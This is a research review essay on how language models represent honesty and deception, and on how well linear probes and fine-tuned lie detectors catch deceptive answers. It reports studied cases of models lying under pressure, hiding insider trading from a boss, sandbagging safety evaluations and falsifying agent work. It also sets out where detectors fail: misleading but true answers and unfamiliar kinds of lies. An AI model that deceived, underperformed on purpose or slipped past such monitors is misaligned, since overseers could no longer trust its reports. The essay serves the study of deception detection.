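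Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against white people. They suggest that models make more errors on unusual text, and that "a White cartoonist" is unusual because writers don't normally mention that someone is white. One of their results fits this hypothesis poorly, because many of the models made similar errors on sentences about African Americans, whose race writers do mention. Prejudice may explain those errors and markedness may explain the errors on sentences about white people, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

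If the hypothesis is right, it affects the honest half of a contrast pair, because an instruction to be honest also states something that people usually leave unsaid. Someone who begins "let me be honest with you" may make the listener wonder whether their earlier statements were honest. The honest prompt could then move a model away from its ordinary state because the request is odd, and researchers would count that movement as part of the honesty share. Kohankhaki and colleagues recommend establishing a person's group from outside the text, for example from how people identify themselves. The equivalent for honesty would be ordinary writing that researchers know from some other source to be sincere.

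### Four predictions

Training text could favour either pole, depending on which of these facts matters most. The table lists four accounts and where evidence for each should appear.

| Account | Relevant property of the text | Pole it favours | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Writers point out deception and pass over honesty | Deception | Larger displacement from a neutral baseline |
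| Frequency | Honest statements, and usually unmarked words, are more common | Honesty | A more reliable linear representation |
| Similarity | Good things vary less than bad things | Honesty | Smaller spread within the class |
| Negation | "Dishonest" is "honest" plus a negative prefix | Honesty | A component that deception shares with other negated concepts |

Research on good and bad outcomes gives the naming account some support. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that language models process negative valence in early layers and positive valence in later ones. The paper mentions a possible parallel with animals, which react faster to threats than to rewards, but also offers a simpler explanation. Words such as "rejected", "failed" and "denied" are distinctive, so a model can detect a bad outcome from the words alone, whereas it needs more context to recognise a good one. If deception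 works the same way, a clean early signal for it may be responding to the vocabulary of lying, and would then miss a deceptive answer that uses none of that vocabulary.

The paper also concludes that positive and negative valence are separate processes, not two ends of one axis. Hollowell's single pleasantness direction does not contradict this, because PCA fits a single line even if the model computes the two ends differently.

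However, a model may not need direct mentions of a concept to represent it, which weakens the naming account. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied why models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, and the researchers proved that this pattern produces a circle in simple word-embedding models. The circle survived even when they removed every sentence containing two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency also depends on the time of year, which still carry information about the months' places in the calendar.

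By the same reasoning, a model could learn a representation of honesty from text that never uses the word, as long as honest and deceptive writing differ in many other words. This hidden variable has two values, and the argument gives no reason to expect a model to represent one more cleanly than the other. The parallel with July is imperfect, though, because the words that go with July are fairly obvious, while a competent liar tries to write exactly what an honest person would.

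The similarity account comes from psychology. *Why good is more alike than bad* (Alves, Koch and Unkelbach, 2017) argues that positive information is more alike than negative information and that this explains many of the differences in how people process the two. *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity* (Alves, 2016) reports that when people arranged words on a screen by similarity, they put the positive words closer together than the negative ones. The result also held for pictures and for events from the participants' own lives.

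People's similarity ratings might reflect closer attention to threats, so the psychologists also measured how often pairs of words from a set of 40 positive and negative words occurred on the same web pages, and how similar the words' contexts were in passages from 738 books. By both measures, the positive words were more alike than the negative words, and the book measure correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings. This result is the most relevant to language models, because they learn from shared contexts and have no threats to attend to.

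Alves explains the pattern by supposing that most qualities are good in moderation and bad at both extremes. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness, and a body temperature can be too high or too low. Two good examples would then fall in the same middle range, while two bad ones could fall at opposite ends. Alves acknowledges that the explanation has exceptions. For example, less poison in the blood is always better.

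Someone can disclose too little or too much of what they know, but disclosing too much is indiscreet rather than dishonest, so deception may not cover two opposite extremes the way failures of courage do. Deception might still vary more than honesty because a question often has one correct answer and many wrong ones. This reason applies to short factual answers, but much less to advice or personal stories, where sincere people say very different things. In the plot of Gemma's activations in *Think Before You Lie*, the honest points cover a wider area than the deceptive ones, which is the opposite of what this account predicts.

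*Is good more alike than bad?* summarises research finding that people use positive words more often but have a more varied vocabulary for negative events and states. Unkelbach, Koch and Alves (2021), in *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias*, likewise treat negative information as rarer and more diverse. If text about deception is divided among bluffing, fraud, flattery and forged evidence, each kind is rarer than deception as a whole. A model might then learn several separate representations of deception, each from relatively few examples, while honesty needs only one.

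On the negation account, a model represents honesty and produces dishonesty by adding a general "not". Unsafe and unhelpful text should then share a component with dishonest text, because all three would contain the same negation. Cao and colleagues mention a finding that language models are much better at supplying a word's antonym than words related to it in other ways. This fits the account, since supplying antonyms would be easy for a model that stored one concept and a way to negate it. But they warn that models may be using a shortcut, because antonyms often appear in the same sentence. The account also explains little about "deceive", "lie" or "fraud", which contain no negative prefix and which writers use more naturally than "dishonest" to describe what somebody did.

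### How often must a concept appear?

The frequency account has the most direct evidence from language models, although this evidence concerns facts and not honesty. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why models represent some relations in a simple linear way and others not. A relation here is a link such as "plays the instrument", which connects Miles Davis to the trumpet. The researchers took a model's activation **s** for the subject, "Miles Davis", at a middle layer and tried to predict the final activation **o**, from which the model produces "trumpet", with one formula for the whole relation:

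**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

They estimated the matrix *W* and the vector **b** from eight examples of each relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would name another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that worked. They then counted how often each subject appeared in the same sequence as its object in about two trillion tokens of training text.

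Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with these joint counts, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone. The causality score was nearly always above 0.9 once a relation's average joint count passed a threshold. This threshold was about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, the smallest of the three models. This held regardless of when in training a relation reached the threshold.

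A model can recall a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84 percent of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training text. So if a probe fails to find a rare concept, the concept may only lack a linear representation, and the model may still be able to use it.

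Extending these results to honesty is a conjecture. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations, because a program can count how often their two terms occur together. They left out associations such as the one between "pilot" and men, since "pilot" does not map to the word "man" in the way that "France" maps to "Paris", and honesty has no second term to count. Their formula also describes a map from many subjects to many objects, whereas an honesty vector is a single direction. Finally, the results are correlations from three models, so they don't establish whether frequency causes the linear representation or accompanies something else that does.

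Even if a threshold of a few thousand occurrences did apply, a large model would probably represent both honesty and deception. A word as rare as "distressed", at 1.6 occurrences per million, would appear about three million times in two trillion tokens, hundreds of times the highest threshold. "Honest", "dishonest", "lie" and "deceive" should all be far above that threshold. Frequency could still matter for narrower concepts, such as an AI system concealing its plans from its developers, which older training text would rarely describe.

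### A small model that learns to track truth

The four accounts concern how people write about honesty and deception. A model might also come to treat truth and falsehood differently because tracking them helps it predict text, even without any words for them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a very small language model to show how this could happen.

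Ravfogel and colleagues assume that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax may go on to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second. As evidence, they use 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event was real. Of the 71,274 events the annotators were certain about, 2.09 percent were false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09 percent of the time, about twice as often as if false events were scattered at random.

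These figures show that denied or cancelled events cluster in articles, but not directly that false claims do. The annotators labelled an event "certain-false" if the text presented it as not having happened, such as the resignation in "the minister did not resign". A newspaper can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

The small model learned from artificial sequences in which true statements do cluster. Each sequence has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random. If the model detects that the first attribute is wrong, it should lower the probability it assigns to the correct second attribute.

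Information theory gives the size of the advantage. Suppose that there are *N* possible attributes, where *N* is large. A model that ignores truth does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the remaining 1 − ρ over all the attributes. Its loss, the standard measure of prediction error, is then log₂(1/ρ) bits on a true sequence and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) + log₂ *N* bits on a false one. A model that knows whether the sequence is true has a loss of 0 on true sequences and log₂ *N* on false ones. The average difference between the two models is

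*H*(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

which is the binary entropy of ρ. When 2.09 percent of sequences are false, it comes to about 0.15 bit per prediction, and when half are false it reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

Exchanging ρ and 1 − ρ leaves the formula unchanged, so the result would still be 0.15 bit if 2.09 percent of sequences were true. The false sequences account for about 0.12 of the 0.15 bit, but only because they are rare. If the true sequences were the rare ones, they would account for that part instead. So the advantage explains why a model would track truth, but not why falsehood in particular should stand out.

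The difference comes from how the model does the tracking. Its single layer adds together one vector for the subject and one for the attribute. Let **s** stand for the component that identifies a subject and **a** for the component that predicts an attribute. In a simplified version, training produces these contributions:

| Token | Contribution |
|---|---|
| capital of France | −**s**(France) + **a**(Paris) |
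| Paris | +**s**(France) − **a**(Paris) |
| Rome | +**s**(Italy) − **a**(Rome) |

If "Paris" follows "capital of France", the two contributions cancel and the sum is zero. If "Rome" follows, all four components remain. They are at right angles, so if each has length 1, their sum has length √4, or 2. In the full model, the cancellation may be incomplete. If the subject contributes its two components with sizes α₁ and β₁ and the attribute with sizes α₂ and β₂, the squared length is smaller for a true pair than for a false one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂. All four sizes are positive, so a true pair always has the shorter vector.

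A linear probe can use a difference in length only after normalisation, which rescales every vector to the same length. The leftover components point in a different direction for every mismatch, and Ravfogel and colleagues proved that no flat boundary separates true from false before normalisation. Suppose that all the vectors share a component of size 1. A true sequence has only this component, so its length is 1 and rescaling leaves the component at 1. In a false sequence, the leftover components bring the total length to √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so rescaling shrinks the shared component to 0.45. A probe can then separate the two with a cutoff between 0.45 and 1.

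The same rescaling improves the model's predictions. In a true sequence, the component that predicts the second attribute is relatively large, so the model predicts it confidently. In a false sequence, the leftovers reduce that component, so the model spreads its probability over more attributes.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a version with more trainable parts on 99 percent true sequences. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps of 128 sequences each, but a linear representation of truth appeared only after about 7,500 steps, and then suddenly. With 99.9 percent true sequences it took longer still, and with no false sequences it never appeared. The model thus had to memorise the correct attributes before it could distinguish true sequences from false ones, and it needed a few false sequences in training to do so. Small transformers trained on short English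 sentences, again with truth clustered by design, showed the same pattern.

This resembles the negation account, because the model stores only correct pairs and detects a falsehood by its failure to match them. Unlike in that account, the falsehood produces the larger displacement from baseline, even though it has no stored content of its own. A concept can therefore depend on its opposite and still be displaced further. Other measures need not agree. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the true class as having the larger variance in a plot of the trained model's activations, which is not what we would expect from cancellation alone.

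It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B by putting other sentences before a factual one. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe could also separate true from false statements with more than 95 percent accuracy in the middle and later layers. Steering the model toward truth with a difference-in-means vector tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

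These results show that Llama tracks truth and that false context affects its answers, but not that true statements cancel inside it. Ravfogel and colleagues think a real model is unlikely to use exactly the same mechanism. The steering vector cannot settle whether true statements cancel, because the researchers computed it without a neutral condition.

The small model shows how an asymmetry could arise without naming, since its training data contain no word for "false". In this model, "true" amounts to the attribute that most often follows a subject. If the training text repeated a popular myth more often than its correction, the myth would cancel and the correction would leave the larger vector. This sense of "true" is close to Comrie's definition of the unmarked member as the more usual and expected one, but further from honesty, which depends on what a speaker believes. A sincere mistake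 about the capital of France would leave the same vector as a lie, and deceiving someone with true sentences would leave none.

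## Is deception one representation or many, and is honesty?

If bad things vary more than good things, as the similarity account holds, a model should need several directions to represent deception and fewer to represent honesty. Its activations should also be more spread out for deceptive text than for honest text. A white lie about a haircut and a forged bank statement seem to have less in common than two honest answers. But honesty varies too, since admitting ignorance is not much like disclosing a conflict of interest.

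### Sixteen kinds of deceptive instruction

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a separate probe for each of 16 kinds of deception, taken from a 1991 taxonomy of human deception. They used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters. Each kind has a deceptive instruction and an honest one. For white lies, the deceptive instruction is to spare people's feelings with a pleasant untruth, and the honest one is to answer plainly even if the truth is mildly negative. As in Zou and colleagues' honesty pairs, the same factual statement follows both instructions. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. They also trained seven control probes on non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking and role-play.

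They then ran every probe on ten sets of the model's own replies and grouped the probes whose scores rose and fell together.

| Probes in the cluster | Correlations within it |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | about 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | about 0.6 to 0.7 |
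| Counterfeit | (one probe) |
| The seven controls | 0.47 to 0.84 |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 instructions reflect a smaller number of directions for deceptive intent. This is plausible, but probes can have correlated scores without having similar directions. Suppose texts vary along two independent coordinates, with a variance of 9 on one and 1 on the other. Probes along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet their scores have a covariance of 9 − 1 = 8 and a variance of 10 each, so they correlate at 0.8. This is a practical concern because the control probes correlate about as strongly as many of the deception probes do, even though joking and protecting privacy have little to do with each other.

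Matching the probe to the kind of deception improves detection, though it is hard to say by how much. A general probe, trained with the usual honest-person and deceptive-person instructions, had an average AUROC of 0.689 over the ten datasets. The best single probe, which the researchers chose on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Using the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is too high, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, and the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to be partly luck. But luck doesn't explain the whole gain, because a probe chosen on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

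In a fairer test, the researchers generated new replies for each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should do best. The probe matched to each kind beat the general probe for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it ranked among the top three probes for only 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Many probes did well on several of the new datasets, which suggests that different kinds of deception share much of the signal.

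Two of the accounts of training text together predict a mixture of common and specific signals. Unkelbach and colleagues' view that negative things are diverse predicts the specific part, and the negation account predicts the common part. However, each probe measures a contrast between deception and honesty, so the specific part could equally come from honesty. For example, the honest instruction for evasion is to answer directly, while the one for bluffing is to express uncertainty. The probes for forgery and counterfeit landed in different clusters, even though their deceptive instructions are almost the same: both are to make up evidence. Their honest instructions differ more, since one is to admit when a claim can't be verified and the other is to cite only sources that exist. So the 16 probes may differ partly because there are several ways to be honest.

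*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) divides deception into components rather than kinds. It separates a persona direction, for the character the model is playing, from a knowledge direction. To find the knowledge direction, the researchers had the model deny knowing the answers to questions it could answer and to questions nobody can, then took the difference in mean activations between the two sets. On this view, a false "I don't know" combines knowing the answer with claiming not to. Both also occur in honest text, the first when a model answers correctly and the second when it truthfully admits ignorance. Deception might therefore need two directions, neither of which is specific to deception.

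### Where deceptive answers fall

The instructions in these experiments told the model to deceive. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception without such instructions. They gave models a list of who can contact whom, with one link in the chain missing, and asked whether the person at one end could reach the person at the other. The right answer is "No". If a model said "Yes" but then correctly answered a question about a shorter stretch containing the same gap, the researchers counted the "Yes" as deceptive, because the second answer showed that the model knew about the gap.

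PCA plots of activations differed between two models. In Gemma-2-9b-it, deceptive answers were rare for lists of three people. As the lists grew, deceptive answers appeared mainly in one cluster, while answers in the other clusters remained honest. This pattern was already visible at layer 11 of 42. In Llama-3.1-8B, deceptive answers were scattered among the others at every list length.

The four accounts of training text don't readily explain this difference, since both models learned from large collections of broadly similar text. Wu and colleagues point out that Gemma gave deceptive answers more often than Llama, so a tight cluster may depend on how often a model behaves this way. The cluster may also reflect the word "Yes" rather than deception, since every deceptive answer to these questions begins with a wrong "Yes". A wrong answer to a hard question, followed by a right answer to an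 easier one, can also be an ordinary mistake. The researchers use a second score to rule out random guessing, but it describes a model's answers as a whole and can't be used to identify which plotted points are lies.

### Honesty as a stable region

*Think Before You Lie* makes the strongest case that the representations of honesty and deception have different shapes. It proposes that honest answers occupy a large, stable region of a model's activation space, while deceptive answers occupy small, unstable ones. As the model reasons, its activations tend to move into the honest region.

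Researchers gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and you will lose a raise if you correct the mistake. The models favoured the honest option about 80 percent of the time when they answered immediately, and more often after reasoning. The researchers then reworded the dilemmas, sampled new reasoning for the same dilemma, or added random noise to the activations while the model reasoned. In all three tests, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones far more readily than honest answers flipped to deceptive ones.

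For resampling, this asymmetry arises because honest answers are more common. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dilemmas and is honest in 800 of them. A second sample comes from the same process as the first, so on average equal numbers of answers switch in each direction. If 80 switch each way, 10 percent of the honest answers have flipped and 40 percent of the deceptive ones. The ratio of the deceptive flip rate to the honest one equals the ratio of honest to deceptive answers, whatever the geometry. Much the same applies to rewording, unless the original wording is special in some way. Noise could have been a better test, because it disturbs the activations directly. But when the models answered immediately, without new reasoning, noise had no significant effect except in one model on one dataset.

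Another comparison partly avoids the problem. The researchers took reasoning from Gemma 3 4B in which the final answer differed from the model's immediate one, with equal numbers of switches toward honesty and toward deception. They stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer. Runs of honest answers were longer than runs of deceptive ones.

The most direct evidence about shape comes from the activations just before the final answer. The researchers measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of honest answers and between pairs of deceptive ones. They also moved in small steps between the two activations in each pair and checked whether the model would still give the same answer at every step.

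| Model | Similarity of honest pairs | Similarity of deceptive pairs | Honest paths that held | Deceptive paths that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 100% | 83.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 100% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

These similarities also give a measure of spread. If every activation is rescaled to length 1, the average squared distance from the class mean is approximately 1 minus the average cosine. The spread is then 0.06 for honest answers and 0.12 for deceptive ones in Gemma 3 12B, and 0.04 and 0.13 in Olmo. The wider spread of deceptive answers is what the similarity account predicts, and the broken paths suggest that deception occupies separate regions in these two models. The other two models show almost no difference in spread, although adding noise along the paths broke somewhat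 more of the deceptive paths than the honest ones.

The result for Gemma 3 12B also conflicts with the three-dimensional plot of the same model, in which honest points cover the wider area. The plot uses an intermediate layer and points from throughout the reasoning, whereas the similarities were measured in the last layer at the end of the reasoning. Honest reasoning might therefore range widely and then converge. Points in a larger region should be less alike, but the honest endpoints are more alike. The researchers nevertheless treat both results as support for a larger honest region.

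Gemini 3 Flash, another Google model, also compared pairs of written reasoning, one ending in honesty and the other in deception, and judged which moved more directly from its opening sentiment to its conclusion. It chose the honest one 68 percent of the time on average, ranging from 57 to 75 percent across two models and two lengths of reasoning. A model that leans toward honesty at the start would produce this pattern even without islands, because it has to change course only when it ends up recommending deception.

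In a related test, Gemini read reasoning from Gemma 3 27B with the decision cut off and predicted what the model would recommend. It was right for about 97 percent of the honest cases and 53 percent of the deceptive ones. Gemini's errors have a pattern, though the researchers describe the second figure as chance. At these rates, given 100 cases of each kind, Gemini would predict deception 56 times and be right 53 times. About half of the deceptive reasoning evidently contained recognisable signs, and Gemini assumed honesty when it found none. A reader would treat a privative opposition the same way, with deception as the marked member.

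### Negation and the truth direction

Truth and falsehood are a second case, where researchers can control the text more closely. Truth is not the same as honesty, but here too one concept might be a negation of the other.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and versions containing "not". Within each set, the models' representations of true and false statements separated clearly. But in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for negated statements was the opposite of the direction for affirmative ones. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and lined up in layers after that.

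The researchers suggest that the model represents both truth and close association. Paris and France are closely associated, so association goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Let **u** be a truth direction and **w** an association direction, at right angles and each of length 1, and let *k* be the strength of association relative to truth. The directions from false to true are then

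**t**_A = **u** + *k***w** for affirmative statements

**t**_N = **u** − *k***w** for negated statements

and the cosine between them is (1 − *k*²)/(1 + *k*²). This is close to −1 when association dominates, 0 when *k* = 1, and 1 when only truth remains. The sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw corresponds to *k* falling from layer to layer.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction that works for all statements and another that reverses under negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer the earlier study examined, each explained about a third, and in later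 layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a transitional stage. The number of directions needed to represent truth depends on the layer, and the same may be true of deception, but Natarajan and colleagues did their clustering at a single layer.

A truth direction for affirmative statements can almost completely reverse on negated ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so it scored the false statement above the true one in about 92% of negated pairs. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6.

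In the early layers, then, "Paris is in Australia" resembles "Paris is not in Australia", because both pair a city with the wrong country. The apparent signal of falsehood is a signal of this mismatch, much as in the small model that Ravfogel and colleagues built. This is not evidence for or against the negation account, which requires a component that negated concepts share whether or not the statements are true. Both **t**_A and **t**_N are differences between statements of the same kind, so anything common to all negated statements cancels out.

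Vicidomini also found that truth looks more complicated when the data are mixed. On 45 pairs of statements about familiar facts, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and a probe using all dimensions had 0.989. On a mixture of two public datasets, the single direction fell to 0.638, while the full probe fell only to 0.841. The ten deception datasets also differ in topic, format and the pressure on the model, so part of the apparent variety of deception may come from differences between the tests.

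### Errors that resemble knowledge

False answers can be either more or less alike than true ones, depending on how the model arrives at them. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put 12,293 factual questions to LLaMA-3-8B and divided its wrong answers into two kinds. In an associated error, the model draws on a real but misleading connection, as when it names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. In an unassociated error, it knows little about the subject and produces something plausible, such as a city as the birthplace of an unfamiliar person. To tell the two apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and called an error associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer.

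At layer 25, correct answers and associated errors each had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within their group, and the two groups overlapped in a plot. Unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, with an average similarity of about 0.5. The best probe distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for associated errors. Fine-tuning also worked better for unassociated errors. After Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind. After the equivalent training for associated errors, it declined 33 percent.

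The similarity account predicts that correct answers should be more uniform than errors, but here they are less uniform than one kind of error and no more uniform than the other. The researchers attribute this to the recall of facts about a subject, which moves the activation in a direction specific to that subject. When the model recalls little, the activation mostly reflects the wording that the questions share, so these answers cluster tightly.

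Spread is therefore a doubtful measure of cleanness, because a class can be compact even if the model has no well-defined concept behind it. If honest answers in Gemma 3 12B are more alike than deceptive ones, honesty might be a single clear concept, or it might be the model's default state when it has no reason to deceive. Telling these apart requires a neutral baseline as well as a measure of spread.

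### Measuring each class separately

Few papers report how each class varies by itself. The information is in the class's covariance matrix. For a class *c* with *n* activations **h**ᵢ and mean **μ**_c, this is

Σ_c = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (**h**ᵢ − **μ**_c)(**h**ᵢ − **μ**_c)ᵀ

The spread of a class is the sum of the diagonal entries of its covariance matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the class's main directions, and (Σλ)²/Σλ² estimates how many directions the class varies along. Four equal eigenvalues give 4, and eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Comparing this estimate for the two classes would show whether deception varies in more ways than honesty, but not how many directions a classifier needs to separate either class from neutral text.

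Standard methods tend to discard this information. One version of Marks and Tegmark's probe corrects for covariance, but it pools the true and false statements into one covariance matrix. Their proof that this probe finds the same direction as logistic regression assumes that both classes have the same covariance, which is what is in question here. Their code and datasets are public, so anyone with access to the LLaMA-2 models could compute a separate matrix for each class.

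Wu and colleagues have also released their code, so the results they plot for Gemma and Llama could be reported as numbers. The cosine similarities in *Think Before You Lie* would be more informative if the mean of all the activations were subtracted first, because a shared offset pushes every cosine toward 1. They should also come from the same dilemmas for honesty and deception, because a model may deceive only in unusual ones. The UK AI Security Institute has released a set of lies and honest answers from outside such dilemmas, generated by a Llama and a Gemma model and labelled by what the model believed.

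Natarajan and colleagues' study may be the easiest to extend, because they printed all 16 pairs of instructions and Gemma-2-9B-IT is free to download. A researcher could compute the mean activation for each honest and each deceptive instruction, using the same factual statements throughout, and compare how widely the two sets of 16 means are scattered. Running the statements with no instruction would provide a baseline for measuring how far each mean shifts. If the honest means were as scattered as the deceptive ones, the variety among the 16 probes would reflect differences among the honest instructions as much as differences among the deceptive ones.

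## Does a low deception score mean that a model is honest?

A deception detector scores each answer and flags those above a threshold. Honest answers should fall below it, but other answers may too, including short stories, sincere mistakes, poems that assert nothing, and any kind of deception missing from the detector's training examples.

If the honest class is only whatever lacks signs of deception, a detector should often score new kinds of deception as honest, because they lack the signs it learned. It should also often score harmless but odd answers as deceptive, if some of those signs accompany any departure from a model's ordinary behaviour. A detector need not make both errors. One that responds to a few specific signs of lying will miss new kinds of deception but ignore most oddities, while one that responds to anything unusual will catch new kinds of deception but also flag harmless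 oddities.

### Alarms on ordinary chat

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set used contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, as Zou and colleagues had done. The other used role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic settings. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on an illegal tip and then hide this from its boss. In another, the model deliberately does badly on safety evaluations.

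The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies. However, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. In their replication, correcting it lowered the share caught to 73.2 percent. The AUROCs should be unaffected, since they don't depend on a threshold.

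The ordinary chat replies provide a neutral condition, which most tests of deception probes lack, but they don't show how often the probe flags honest replies in suspicious situations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) quotes a caveat from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that the probe depends partly on whether the scenario is related to deception. An honest trading bot's reply to questions about insider trading might therefore score well above ordinary chat. The high AUROCs show that deceptive replies usually score higher than such honest replies, but not that the honest ones stay below the threshold.

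A probe can also have a high AUROC and still miss many lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe used to detect falsified work in records of a Gemini model acting as an agent. When the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1 percent of neutral turns, the probe detected only 18.9 percent of the records with falsified work. At 2 percent, it detected 56.8 percent. Most records with falsified work evidently scored higher than most neutral turns but lower than the highest-scoring 1 percent of them.

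### Deception unlike the training examples

An average over several kinds of deception can hide a complete failure on one of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a detector on Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 2,979 deceptive replies in the test, 2,708 came from a model that had been told to deceive, and 271 came without any such instruction. The detector separated the instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly, but barely distinguished the spontaneous kind. Since both kinds are compared with the same truthful replies, the overall AUROC is their weighted average. An AUROC of 0.98 on instructed deception and 0.5 on spontaneous deception, for example, would give

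0.91 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains probes on each kind of deception and tests them on the other. Natarajan and colleagues recommend building separate probes for specific threats.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied lies would help. They recorded what models said when asked neutrally, then put them under pressure to contradict it. In one of the 12 settings, a chess-playing model is warned in its system prompt that it will be deleted if its rating rises too far. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied, using half of the lie types for training and the rest for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the training types, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better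 than asking a model without this training.

These detectors are fine-tuned models rather than probes, so their failure is weak evidence about how a model represents lies. An AUROC of 0.70 also doesn't show whether new lies look honest or honest answers in new settings look deceptive. Hopkins and colleagues do report that detectors missed some lies even after being trained on them. In one such case, a model chose an answer because the researchers had marked it with a star, then gave a different reason for its choice. But the model may not have had access to the real reason, in which case it was not lying and a low score was correct. Labels were a problem throughout, as a second model with access to the full record changed about 25 percent of them.

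### Misleading answers that are true

Detecting falsehoods is a simpler alternative to detecting deceptive intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) suggest in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a detector of knowing falsehoods could also catch strategic deception, though it would miss more cases. It could perhaps do this by asking the model follow-up questions and checking its replies.

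In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) objects that people often deceive without saying anything false. In a well-known American perjury case, an examiner asked a man named Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts. He replied truthfully that his company had had one for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also had personal accounts.

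To test whether probes detect such answers, Berger wrote questions with three possible answers each. One question was what industry Broadcom operates in. The honest answer was semiconductors, the lie was energy, and the misleading answer was that Broadcom originally made LEDs. Berger trained truth probes on about 6,200 true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers in a short dialogue, and applied each probe to test answers in the same format.

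| Model | Format | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statement alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

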